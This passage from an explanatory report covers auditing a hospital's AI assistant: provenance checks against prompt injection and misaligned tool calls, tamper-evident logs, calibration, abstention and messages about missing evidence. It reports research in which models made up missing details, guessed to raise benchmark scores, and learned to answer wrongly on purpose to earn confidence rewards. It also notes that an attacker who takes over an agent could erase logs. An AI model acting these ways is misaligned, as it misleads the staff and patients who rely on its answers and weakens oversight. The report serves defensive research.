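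Fan and colleagues tested PACT on AgentDojo, a set of 97 harmless tasks and 27 attacks. GPT-4o-mini completed 59.8% of the harmless tasks with no defence, 46.4% with PACT and 30.9% with CaMeL. Both defences stopped every attack. For the three strongest models tested, all now old, PACT's advantage over CaMeL was 8 to 16 percentage points.

PACT's main weakness is that it often has to infer where a value came from. It does this by matching text, using a language model for unclear cases, and it identified the source correctly only 77.4% of the time on 20 real tools. The hospital could avoid much of this inference if ordinary software copied the recipient from the registration system. PACT also does not block harmful text in a field that may contain outside content.

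### Testing provenance checks on honest mistakes

A wrong value can also come from a misunderstanding rather than an attack. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) introduces ProvenanceGuard, a system for such cases. Before a tool changes anything, the system looks for evidence supporting the call in the user's request, the tool's documentation and the results of earlier calls. The check has three stages, each of which can block the call.

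1. A language model checks whether the tool suits the task. If the user wants to request $30 from Daniel, a tool that sends Daniel money fails.
2. The model then looks for a source for each value that should have one. An amount of $300 fails if the user wrote $30, but $1,700 passes if the user owes two months' rent at $850 a month.
3. Finally, the model checks whether the context leaves only one reasonable action. "Handle it" could mean paying a bill or rejecting it, so neither should go ahead. The model does not see the agent's proposed action at this stage, because it might simply find reasons to justify it.

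She and her colleagues compared ProvenanceGuard with a single prompt that asked a model whether an action was misaligned, meaning it departed from what the user wanted. They ran both methods with 11 models, five times on each case. The first test had 148 cases of misaligned actions, mostly resulting from incomplete requests. The single prompt missed 44.3% of them and ProvenanceGuard missed 2.1%. In a second test, with 62 cases and a wider mix of mistakes, the single prompt missed 32.4% and ProvenanceGuard missed 18.7%.

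ProvenanceGuard also interrupted good work less often in the second test, stopping 13.0% of 326 runs in which the agent was doing the task correctly, compared with 31.2% for the single prompt. With GPT-5 as the checker, the single prompt missed fewer bad actions than ProvenanceGuard (2.3% against 7.4%), but partly because it stopped runs more readily, including 45.2% of the successful ones.

The extra checks cost about one cent per case on average, and took around three seconds with a small commercial model. That delay would not matter for Ms A's scan.

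The evidence on false alarms is more limited for incomplete requests, because the first test included only 34 cases in which the agent had acted properly. ProvenanceGuard stopped 14.5% of these and the single prompt stopped 10.9%, but the sample is too small to tell whether the difference is real. ProvenanceGuard also relies on the agent's own plan, so it can approve a call that fits a mistaken plan. The test data contained no plans, so GPT-5 reconstructed them after seeing the agents' calls, which may have made the calls fit the plans unusually well.

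ProvenanceGuard does not check text that the model is supposed to compose. It could detect an urgent flag that nobody had requested, but it would let through a false sentence in the summary about six weeks of physiotherapy, so the hospital would still need to check the citations.

### Making changes to the log detectable

Records are of little use in a dispute if someone could have rewritten them. A tamper-evident log makes such changes detectable. In the usual method, software calculates a short fingerprint, called a hash, from each record and the fingerprint before it:

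hₙ = H(recordₙ, hₙ₋₁)

If someone changes "urgent: yes" to "urgent: no" in record 40, the record's fingerprint no longer matches the one that went into record 41. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate every later fingerprint, or delete the most recent records. The hospital can guard against this by regularly giving the latest fingerprint to an outside party, because a rewritten log would not match it.

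The assistant should be able to add records but not alter them. Otherwise, as Surapani and colleagues point out, an attacker who took over the agent could erase the evidence. Wang and colleagues found no mention of tamper-evident logs in the descriptions of the tracing systems they reviewed. Even a perfect tamper-evident log only shows that nobody changed a record later, so if the harness recorded the wrong source for an address, the mistake stays in the log.

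### Storage, privacy and access

Full logs can become very large because the harness resends everything so far to the model at each step. If a 30-step task adds 2,000 tokens per step, the inputs total 930,000 tokens, of which only 60,000 are new. The log can store just the new material. Surapani and colleagues also suggest keeping full provenance for high-risk actions and summaries for the rest. But a bad address may turn out to have come from a routine search that was only summarized.

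Logs from different systems are hard to join. One system may record tool calls in structured fields while another stores a conversation as free text, and their clocks may be out of sync. Wang and colleagues found few formats that cover all of documents, tool calls, memory and messages between agents. The hospital could give each task a number and have its own systems include it in their records, but it cannot easily make an insurer's system do the same.

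The most serious risk is to privacy. A log of everything the model read is a second copy of patients' records, outside the system that controls access to them. If a faulty search once returned a line from Ms A's psychiatrist, that line would stay in the log even after the search was fixed. Surapani and colleagues warn that a complete log is a high-value target for attackers.

The record of Ms A's request reduces this risk by naming documents and versions instead of copying them. Anyone who wants to read the doctor's note then needs permission to open it. This works only if the record system keeps old versions. When the hospital has to keep a copy of the text, it can encrypt the copy, store it separately and put only its fingerprint in the log. It can then delete the text without breaking the chain, though an auditor can no longer read it. Someone could work out a short entry such as a date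 of birth by calculating the fingerprint of every possible date, so the software should mix in a secret random number and delete it along with the text.

The hospital also has to decide how long to keep each part. It might delete full inputs after a month, once engineers have had time to investigate faults, and keep the action records for as long as an insurer or patient can dispute a request. Record-keeping law may require longer.

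Access to the log should depend on the reader's job. Mr B needs the records of requests he handled, while an engineer can usually work with patients' details masked. An auditor may need to read everything but should not be able to edit it. The system should also record who reads the log. The assistant rarely needs old logs to prepare a new request, and letting it read them would create the same risks as a shared memory.

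## Estimating how likely an answer is to be wrong

A provenance record can show that the assistant took "six weeks" from a doctor's note, but not how likely the assistant is to have misread the note. Mr B has time to check only some statements carefully, so an estimate of which are probably wrong would help him a lot. The hospital can estimate this in several ways, but it has to test the estimates before anyone relies on them.

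### Calibration and ranking

Confidence is calibrated when it matches the share of answers that prove correct. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a weather forecaster. It should rain on about 70% of the days forecast to have a 70% chance of rain, and the same should hold for every other percentage.

Suppose the hospital asks its assistant 1,000 questions about old records, such as how long a patient's physiotherapy lasted, and staff check the answers.

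| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 400 | 368 | 92% |
| 80% | 300 | 210 | 70% |
| 60% | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 50% | 100 | 30 | 30% |

This assistant is overconfident at every confidence level. A common summary is the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers at each level. Here it is 0.4 × 3 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 8.2 percentage points, or 0.082.

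An assistant can be well calibrated without helping Mr B decide which answers to check. About 71% of the answers in the table are correct, so an assistant that gave the same answers and stated 71% confidence in each one would have almost no calibration error, but that figure would be the same for right and wrong answers.

He also needs the assistant to rank right answers above wrong ones. Researchers usually measure this with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The assistant in the table scores about 0.77, and the one that always states 71% scores 0.5.

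Poor calibration is the easier fault to fix. The hospital's own test shows that answers marked "80%" are right 70% of the time, so software can replace every "80%" with "70%". Relabelling cannot separate the 210 right answers in that row from the 90 wrong ones.

A model can have low calibration error and still be wrong often. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a 2026 version of their work, Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has no calibration error.

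### Answering fewer questions

If the ranking is at all accurate, the assistant can make fewer errors by abstaining, which means declining to answer when the evidence or its confidence is too weak. The hospital has these choices for the same 1,000 answers.

| Lowest confidence at which it answers | Share of questions answered | Error rate among answers | Correct answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
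| 95% | 40% | 8.0% | 340 |
| 80% | 70% | 17.4% | 130 |
| 60% | 90% | 24.7% | 30 |
| 50% | 100% | 29.2% | 0 |

If the assistant answers only at 95% confidence, its error rate falls from 29.2% to 8.0%, but staff then have to look up 600 answers themselves, including 340 that the assistant had right. An accuracy figure therefore means little without the share of questions answered. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) describes two models that both score 85%, although one declines to answer 5% of problems and the other 40%.

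The better an assistant ranks its answers by how likely they are to be wrong, the fewer correct answers it withholds for the same error rate. In *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026), small models trained to abstain when a signal of doubt was strong avoided about seven wrong answers for each correct answer they withheld.

### Where the estimate comes from

#### Token probabilities

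A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so software can multiply the probabilities of the tokens in an answer to get the probability of the whole answer. This takes almost no extra computation, because the model has already calculated the token probabilities.

The result is the probability of a particular wording, which may be one of many ways to state a fact. If the model gives "six weeks" a probability of 0.60, "6 weeks" 0.25 and "42 days" 0.05, the total probability of that duration is 0.90, but the printed answer scores only 0.60. A phrase such as "six weeks of physiotherapy" could also score well merely because it is common, regardless of what Ms A's record contains.

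Later training can also distort the probabilities. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's results showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after its first stage of training and much less so after reinforcement learning.

A variant called P(True) avoids the problem of wording. Software shows the model its own answer in a new conversation, asks whether it is correct, and reads the probability the model assigns to "yes". This probability still has to be calibrated on questions with known answers before anyone can treat it as the chance that the answer is right.

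#### A number the model states

The harness can ask the model to state its confidence from 0 to 100. This can work well, even with models whose token probabilities are not available. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared confidence signals from five models on long research tasks. The models' stated confidence at the end of a task had an average AUROC of 0.85, while a standard measure based on token probabilities ranged from 0.48 to 0.85, depending on the model and the test.

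A model's stated confidence need not match its accuracy or guide what it does next. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) told models how many points they would lose for a wrong answer and varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100. Neither the models' stated confidence nor their willingness to answer changed much.

A model can be overconfident even when it answers from retrieved documents. *CalibraRL* (2026) describes one such model, which had a calibration error of 0.318 and gave many of its wrong answers with a confidence above 0.8.

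#### Agreement among repeated answers

Because a model picks tokens partly at random, the same question can produce different answers. If the assistant is asked a question ten times and answers "six weeks" every time, that answer is more likely to be right than if the assistant gives five different durations.

Kalai and colleagues tested a simple version of this in the 2026 paper. Each model answered 4,326 factual questions twice, then judged whether its two answers were consistent, and abstained if they were not. Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers fell from about 28% of questions to 9%, while its correct answers fell from 71% to 61%. GPT-5's wrong answers fell from about 44% to 14%, and its correct answers from 49% to 42%.

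Someone has to decide when two answers agree, because "six weeks" and "42 days" share no words. In 2024, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues published a method in *Nature* called semantic entropy. The software collects several answers and groups those with the same meaning. It then calculates

H = −Σ p(g) × log p(g),

where p(g) is the share of answers in group g and Σ means adding up over all the groups. If all ten answers mean six weeks, H is 0. If seven mean six weeks, two mean four weeks and one means eight weeks, H is about 0.80. Ten different answers give the maximum, about 2.30. (These figures use natural logarithms. The full method can weight answers by their token probabilities instead of counting them.)

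Comparing repeated answers can detect a model's uncertainty, but not a mistake it makes every time. If the record mentions six sessions and the model always reads this as six weeks, H is 0 even though the answer is wrong. The method also multiplies the computation needed. For two models, Li and colleagues ran each task eight times to calculate a count-based version of semantic entropy. It ranked answers better than stated confidence did on a test of expert knowledge, but worse on both tests of web research.

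#### A separate checking model

A second model can read the question, answer and evidence, and estimate whether the answer is right. Its estimate is not biased by having produced the answer, and the hospital can train it on its own past mistakes. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) presents a system that uses features of an agent's whole run, such as how its confidence rose or fell between steps, to predict whether the agent succeeded. Training this system requires runs labelled as successes or failures, which are expensive to collect.

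A model that checks another model's answer makes its own errors, and if the two are similar it may make the same ones. Kalai and colleagues note that language models acting as judges sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct. The checker also cannot supply missing evidence, so asking both models adds little if neither can open the physiotherapy system.

For Ms A's request, comparing the draft with the record is more useful than any of these signals. The estimates help most with statements that software cannot look up, such as a summary of a doctor's opinion.

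### Returning a set of options

Conformal prediction turns a model's rough probabilities into a set of options that contains the correct one at a chosen rate. For example, an assistant might have to tell from a referral letter whether a scan is for the left knee, the right knee or both, and the hospital might want the set to include the correct option at least 90% of the time.

1. The hospital collects 99 past letters for which it knows the right option. For each, it calculates a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to that option, so a high score means the model did badly.
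2. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 90th. Suppose this is 0.80. (In general, for n past cases and a permitted miss rate α, it takes the score at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.)
3. For a new letter, it keeps every option whose score would be 0.80 or less, which means every option with a probability of at least 0.20.

If the model assigns 0.70 to "left knee", 0.25 to "right knee" and 0.05 to "both knees", the set contains "left knee" and "right knee", and the assistant asks the clerk. If the model assigns 0.92 to "left knee", the set contains only that option and the assistant can go ahead.

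*Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) introduced this idea for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. In its system, KnowNo, a language model suggests what the robot might do and conformal prediction narrows the options. The robot acts if only one option is left and asks for help if there are more.

The method works even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, although poor probabilities produce larger sets and so more questions. The 90% is an average over all letters, so the rate could be 97% for typed letters and 60% for handwritten ones. A set with one option can still be wrong. The right option also has to be on the list, so the method would fail on a letter about a hip.

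The guarantee applies only if a new letter could just as well have been one of the 99 calibration cases. It no longer holds if the hospital starts taking referrals from a clinic that writes its letters differently.

Two experiments with ordinary confidence cut-offs show how much this assumption matters. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) split test questions at random, set a cut-off on one half to produce a chosen abstention rate, and applied it to the other half. On average, the actual rate was within 1.2 percentage points of the target. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) calibrated confidence on one collection of trivia questions and applied the cut-off to a different collection. At a 75% threshold, this scored worse than telling the models that they could reply "I abstain". A hospital should therefore calibrate on its own recent cases and recalibrate when the work changes.

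### When an answer is worth giving

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it must be before it answers, and scoring it to match. For a threshold t, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If p is the chance that the answer is right, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Answering is worthwhile when this is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, and cancelling −pt from both sides leaves p > t.

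With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper mistakenly prints 2 for this case, and the 2026 version has 3.) An answer with an 80% chance of being right scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average. At 75%, the expected score is zero. At 60%, it is −0.6, so the model should abstain.

The rule fails when an assistant is overconfident. The assistant in the calibration table would answer whenever its stated confidence was 80%, since that exceeds the 75% threshold. But those answers are right only 70% of the time, so answering loses 0.2 points on average.

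The threshold should reflect the cost of an error. With the earlier costs of $2,000 for an error and $5 for a question, it would be 1 − $5/$2,000, or 99.75%. To be reasonably sure that the assistant meets that standard, the hospital would have to check about 1,200 of the assistant's most confident answers and find no errors. Models that aren't given a threshold use a far lower one. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 3 27B tended to answer whenever its confidence was above about 39%.

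### Whether scoring teaches models to guess

If a wrong answer carries no penalty, t is 0 and any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that this is a main reason why models still invent facts. They examined ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth gave partial credit, but under its instructions "I don't know" could still rank below an answer containing factual errors. Developers choose between models by their scores on such tests, so they tend to choose models that guess.

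Accuracy scores don't distinguish wrong answers from declined ones. On the 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and its GPT-5-mini 16.0%, so o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy. But o4-mini gave wrong answers to 76.8% and GPT-5-mini to 20.8%, because GPT-5-mini declined to answer most of the questions. Anyone who had to act on the answers would surely prefer GPT-5-mini.

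The arithmetic is undisputed, but it is less clear how much of the problem scoring explains. Kalai and colleagues also trace errors to the first stage of training, where a model learns rare facts badly. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after that stage. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that they name both lack of knowledge and the incentive to guess as causes but do not separate the two experimentally.

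Training experiments support the argument about incentives. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) found that rewarding models only for correct answers often made their calibration worse. Adding a penalty called the Brier score improved calibration without reducing accuracy. The score is the squared gap between the stated confidence and the result, so a model that states 90% loses 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Over many answers, a model loses least by stating its true chance of being right. Such rewards need careful design, though. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes models that learned to earn some confidence rewards by getting answers wrong on purpose, mostly by abstaining.

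#### Does stating the threshold help?

Kalai and colleagues' proposed remedy has had mixed results. In the 2026 version, they told Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 how the test would be scored. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

Moon's experiment suggests that models can abstain more often for reasons that have little to do with the threshold. Moon gave the scoring rule, with a threshold of 75%, to 12 versions of small open models. Adding one line that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points when the threshold rose from 50% to 90%, a change that should have made the models more cautious.

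The models barely followed the threshold even when they did not have to estimate their own confidence. In a further test, Moon gave them a candidate answer, the probability that it was correct and the threshold, so they only had to compare two numbers. They scored 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly.

In *Efficiency Hallucination* (2026), researchers asked models to make code faster and stated a penalty that matched a 90% threshold. Claude and GPT models each abstained, on average, in 53% of the cases where they should have left the code alone, and Gemini models in 27%. None abstained when a real improvement was possible. These results are encouraging, but the test used only one threshold, so the models may have responded to the option to abstain rather than to the threshold itself.

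Training may work better than instructions. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) presents a method for teaching models to adjust to the threshold in the prompt, after an earlier method had failed to produce different behaviour at different thresholds. A model that Moon trained for the same purpose did not consistently follow thresholds that were absent from its training. For now, the hospital should have software outside the model compare a calibrated confidence with the threshold. This at least ensures that raising the threshold never leads to more answers.

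Kalai and colleagues acknowledge the practical objection that people rarely state a threshold when they ask a question. A clerk who asks when Ms A's treatment ended will not add that a wrong answer loses three points, so the hospital would have to set the threshold for each kind of task.

### Tests with unanswerable questions

Some questions cannot be answered from the material provided, however capable the model is. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but does not mention the dog's weight. The benchmark combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 such questions, including ones with false premises, missing details or out-of-date answers. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models and measured how often each abstained when it should have.

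The results varied widely between datasets. Models were nearly perfect on one set of questions that nobody can answer, but on MediQ, a set of medical questions, they almost never abstained when they should have. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two models trained to reason step by step with their original versions and found that the training made abstention worse, by 24% on average. The reasoning often contained expressions of doubt that were missing from the final answer. Sometimes the model made up the missing detail and used it to solve the problem, as an assistant would if it supplied Ms A's missing treatment dates. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also reports evidence that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem can be solved but still fail to abstain when it can't.

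A prompt that described when to abstain helped, with little increase in needless abstention. An automated judge scored the answers, and its scores matched people's on 88% of a sample. The models are also old, from the time of GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1.

Newer models can do much better when the unknown is easy to spot. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models by asking how well known various bacteria were, using invented species names and allowing "NA" as a reply. The models made up an answer 33.6% of the time. GPT-5 correctly identified 97.5% of the names as unknown, the much smaller GPT-5 nano 99.5%, and a small Llama model only 8%.

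An invented bacterium is an easier case than Ms A's because nothing in the prompt suggests an answer. Her file contains an X-ray report, a doctor's note and perhaps a letter recommending physiotherapy, and these make a duration of treatment look plausible.

### Confidence over many steps

Small risks add up when an agent takes many steps. If each step independently has a 99% chance of being right, and every step has to be right, a 50-step task succeeds about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰).

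Multiplying an agent's confidence at each step to estimate the chance that the whole task succeeds compounds any overconfidence. Suppose an agent states 95% confidence at each of ten steps but is right 85% of the time. The product of its stated confidences is about 60%, but the real chance of success is about 20%. In a test on chains of questions, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) found that multiplication turned calibration errors of 0.16 to 0.20 for single steps into 0.36 to 0.53 for the whole chain. Software trained to combine the same confidences removed most of this error.

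The steps of a real task are not independent. Early mistakes can carry forward, but an agent can also notice a dead end and recover. Li and colleagues found that, because agents can recover, confidence in the middle of a task is a poor guide to the result. They had the five models research hard questions, with up to 80 tool calls for each, and recorded their confidence at every step. Halfway through, no confidence signal had an average AUROC above 0.60. At 90% of the way through, all were still below 0.70, and the AUROC of stated confidence reached 0.85 only at the end.

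On one set of questions, agents switched to a new line of search at least once in 87% of runs, and the average was 8.5 switches. Low confidence before a switch was often about a search that the agent then abandoned. Confidence at the last step was on average 15 points higher than in the first 70% of the run when the run succeeded, and 6 points lower when it failed. Li and colleagues therefore recommend letting the agent finish, then starting again if its final confidence is low. In their experiments, this worked better than intervening partway through.

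Training may still make early warnings possible. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) describes a small model trained to estimate the whole task's chance of success at each step and scored on the eventual result. On recorded runs from text-based games and a simulated online shop, the AUROC rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. In live runs of one of the games, the calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the agent completed as many tasks as before. These tasks are simpler and more repetitive than open-ended research, so the two results do not really conflict.

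An assistant can safely finish a task before checking its confidence only if the steps can be undone. The hospital's assistant can search the records and write a draft without committing anyone to anything, so it can estimate its confidence once the draft is complete, but it must do so before the sending tool runs.

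## Telling users about missing evidence and low confidence

Suppose it is the morning of 5 November and Mr B has not yet found the physiotherapy record. The assistant ends its draft with "Some information may be incomplete. Please verify before sending." The warning is true but almost useless, because Mr B can't tell from it which statement is in doubt, whether the assistant looked for the evidence, or where to look for it.

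### Four problems behind one warning

A slightly better warning, "The physiotherapy could not be confirmed", still fits at least four situations, and each calls for a different next step.

| What happened | Example in Ms A's case | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The search found nothing | The physiotherapy system has no entry for her | Ask her whether she had treatment elsewhere |
| A source could not be opened | The assistant has no access to the physiotherapy system | Have someone with access open it |
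| The sources conflict | The record lists three weeks of treatment, but a discharge letter says six | Show both and ask the physiotherapist |
| The evidence is weak | A letter recommends six weeks of treatment | Look for proof that it took place |

If Mr B misreads the second situation as the first, he may spend the morning phoning outside clinics while the record sits in the hospital's own system. (Records that permissions hide need more care, because even mentioning one can disclose something.)

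A model may not detect a conflict between sources. In *LIT-RAGBench*, a 2026 benchmark of how models use retrieved documents, Claude Sonnet 4 detected every contradiction, but many other models relied on one source without checking it against the rest.

Weak evidence needs the most explanation because it often narrows an answer without settling it. *CLADE* (2026) points out that existing methods can detect partial support but not identify what kind of information is missing. In Ms A's case, the useful message is "treatment recommended on 1 September, no record of attendance", which Mr B can follow up.

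### When "not found" means "there is none"

A failed search justifies the answer "no" only if the search covered everything the question asked about. Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, state this precisely. Let S(q) be the scope of the question and S(E) the scope of the evidence. The absence of a record justifies "no" if the evidence is complete for S(E) and

S(q) ⊆ S(E).

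Otherwise the answer is "unknown". The insurer wants to know whether Ms A had physiotherapy anywhere in the last six months. Even a complete search of the hospital's physiotherapy system would not cover private clinics, so the assistant could report at most "no physiotherapy at this hospital since 5 May".

Min and colleagues tested three fairly small models on pairs of questions with identical facts that differed only in the source's coverage. Without special instructions, the models often answered "no" when "unknown" was correct: Qwen3.5-9B in 37.2% of cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 40.8% and Gemma-4-12B in 76.0%. When the researchers stated the rule and asked for step-by-step reasoning, these rates fell to 27.9%, 12.4% and 24.8%.

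The models did worst when only the type of source implied that it was incomplete. In those cases, they answered "unknown" at most 27.9% of the time under any of four main sets of instructions. An assistant's own search results are often incomplete in this way, since a list of the ten closest passages is not a complete list of records.

Telling a model to be cautious only partly solves the problem. Min and colleagues found that it reduced false "no" answers but made models answer "unknown" more often when the evidence justified "no". When they asked the models to describe what the evidence covered, the models most often made their first mistake in that description. The hospital should therefore have ordinary software record what each search covered, so the model doesn't have to infer it.

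### How a system can detect the gap

#### A checklist of required items

For routine work, the hospital knows in advance what evidence it needs. Software can keep a list for each insurer and give every item a status, such as found, not found, not checked or conflicting. Ms A's list would include the start date, the last session and the outcome of treatment. Users can then see that a date is missing even if the draft sounds complete.

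A checklist works only for questions somebody has listed. If Mr B asks one that isn't listed, such as why an earlier request failed, the assistant needs another way to judge whether the records it fetched contain the answer.

#### A test of whether the text is sufficient

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study from Google and two universities, defines retrieved text as sufficient if it contains the information needed for a definite, plausible answer. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient, because Paris could be in France or Texas. The text would be sufficient if it also said that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, because that indicates the Paris in France.

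This test needs only the question and the text, so a checking model can apply it before the assistant writes anything. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. Smaller, cheaper checkers are now available. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, built one that combines three signals: whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any passage offers an answer, and whether a small language model judges the passages sufficient together. Given a sufficient and an insufficient set of passages, it ranked the sufficient one higher 83.7% of the time, compared with 78.4% for a leading commercial model. It took about 37 milliseconds per question.

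That is fast enough to run on every question but not accurate enough to replace the checklist. The test also doesn't settle what the assistant should do when the text is insufficient. Joren and colleagues found that leading models of 2024 answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly in such cases, partly from what they had learned in training. Refusing all such questions would lose those correct answers, so the researchers combined the sufficiency test with the model's own confidence. For Ms A's request, the hospital should be stricter and not accept a guess about her treatment dates, even one that might be correct.

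The assistant can also search again when the test fails. CORA, an experimental assistant for dermatologists, does this up to three times. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) report in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* that CORA rated its evidence sufficient for only 45.5% of 4,855 exam-style questions, even though it could search guidelines, textbooks and case reports. It may have wrongly rated the evidence insufficient for some of the rest, but a hospital should still expect gaps to be common.

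#### A log of failed searches

The checklist and the sufficiency test can reveal that something is missing, but not why. To show why, the harness has to log the system, date range and result of each search. A badly written tool may return the same empty list when a patient has no record, when the system is down and when the assistant lacks permission. Tools should return a different code for each case.

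Chen and colleagues note that searches by meaning always return the closest passages, even when the answer is nowhere in the index. A search for Ms A's treatment dates might return a leaflet about knee exercises, and the log would record the search as successful. The software therefore has to record whether the search found the required item, as well as whether it returned any text.

### Why retrieved text makes a model readier to answer

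Retrieval often makes an assistant less careful about missing evidence, even though the model can compare the question with the documents. Joren and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Much of that drop is desirable, since the documents often contained the answer. But Chen and colleagues cite another result from the same work, in which wrong answers rose from 10.2% with no documents to 66.1% with insufficient ones.

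Joren and colleagues suggest that any relevant-looking text may raise the model's confidence, much as Ms A's file makes a duration of treatment look plausible. *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering* (2026) adds that if every training example rewards an answer, the model never learns what to do when the documents don't support one.

Instructions do not reliably make models abstain when evidence is missing. Chen and colleagues told 12 open models to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered 40.0% to 99.3% of such questions, and some also refused more than a quarter of the questions they could have answered. Training on matched examples with and without supporting evidence worked better in the *Regime Boundary Alignment* experiments. Models learned to abstain when retrieval had missed the answer, with no clear loss of accuracy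 elsewhere. But the method does not yet cover partly relevant evidence, such as that in Ms A's file.

Wrong evidence needs a different check from missing evidence. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, gave three small models retrieved passages and told them to abstain if the passages were insufficient. The models answered at most 3% of the time when every supporting passage was removed. This is much better than the result in Chen and colleagues' test, probably because that test often left part of the evidence in place. When Setiawan altered one passage to support a false answer, the models answered 41.6% of the time, and most of those answers repeated the planted error. A sufficiency test would not catch this, because the false passage contains an answer. If someone typed the wrong treatment dates into Ms A's record, the assistant could detect the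 mistake only by comparing the record with another source.

### The message about Ms A's record

With a checklist and a search log, software can fill in most of the message to Mr B:

> The assistant has not checked Ms A's physiotherapy dates because it cannot open the physiotherapy system. It found no treatment dates in her imaging reports and doctors' notes since 5 May, but she may still have had treatment. Could you please open her physiotherapy record and attach it? If it has no entry since 5 May, could you ask her whether she had treatment elsewhere?

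The message should appear beside the blank date field, where Mr B will be looking, not at the end of the draft. It states the failure, limits the claim to the records the assistant searched, and gives him a next step.

*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) ranks messages in a similar way. On its five-point scale, a general "please consult a doctor" scores 2, and naming the source of the uncertainty scores 3. To get the top score, a message must separate what is established from what is probable or unresolved, and suggest a proportionate next step where one would help. The rubric is a proposal for judging answers, so it does not show that higher-scoring messages lead to better decisions.

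The hospital should avoid letting a model reword such messages. *Possible or Definite?* (2026) found that models rewriting clinical text changed how certain it sounded, even when explicitly told to preserve the uncertainty. A doctor's "possible meniscus tear" could become "meniscus tear", and no warning would appear because the draft would no longer express uncertainty. Software can reduce this risk by showing the doctor's own words next to the model's.

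### What readers infer from wording

When a message has no explicit statement of doubt, people judge an answer by how it reads. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed people questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. People's estimates scored about 0.59 to 0.60, only slightly better than chance. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors.

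People responded to "I am not sure" and "I am somewhat sure". Steyvers and colleagues then selected the trials in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In those trials, people's estimates were closer to the truth, but their own answers to the questions were no more accurate. Most participants lacked the expertise to find a better answer, and in 82% of responses they chose the model's. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps Mr B more, because he can open the record.

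Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people yes-or-no medical questions and let them look things up. Most also had help from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong half the time. When half of the engine's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people got 72.8% of the questions right, compared with 63.9% when no answers did. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" raised accuracy less, to 67.9%, and that rise could have been chance. People with no AI help got 74.2%, so the hedges reduced the harm from an inaccurate engine but did not make using it better than having no AI help.

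The researchers added hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than unhedged ones, and the benefit came from general caution. On questions the engine got wrong, the first-person group's accuracy was 52.0% with a hedge and 43.6% without. On questions it got right, the group's accuracy was 89.2% with a hedge and 92.2% without. Hedges that matched the engine's actual errors might work better.

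### Words, numbers, colours and passages

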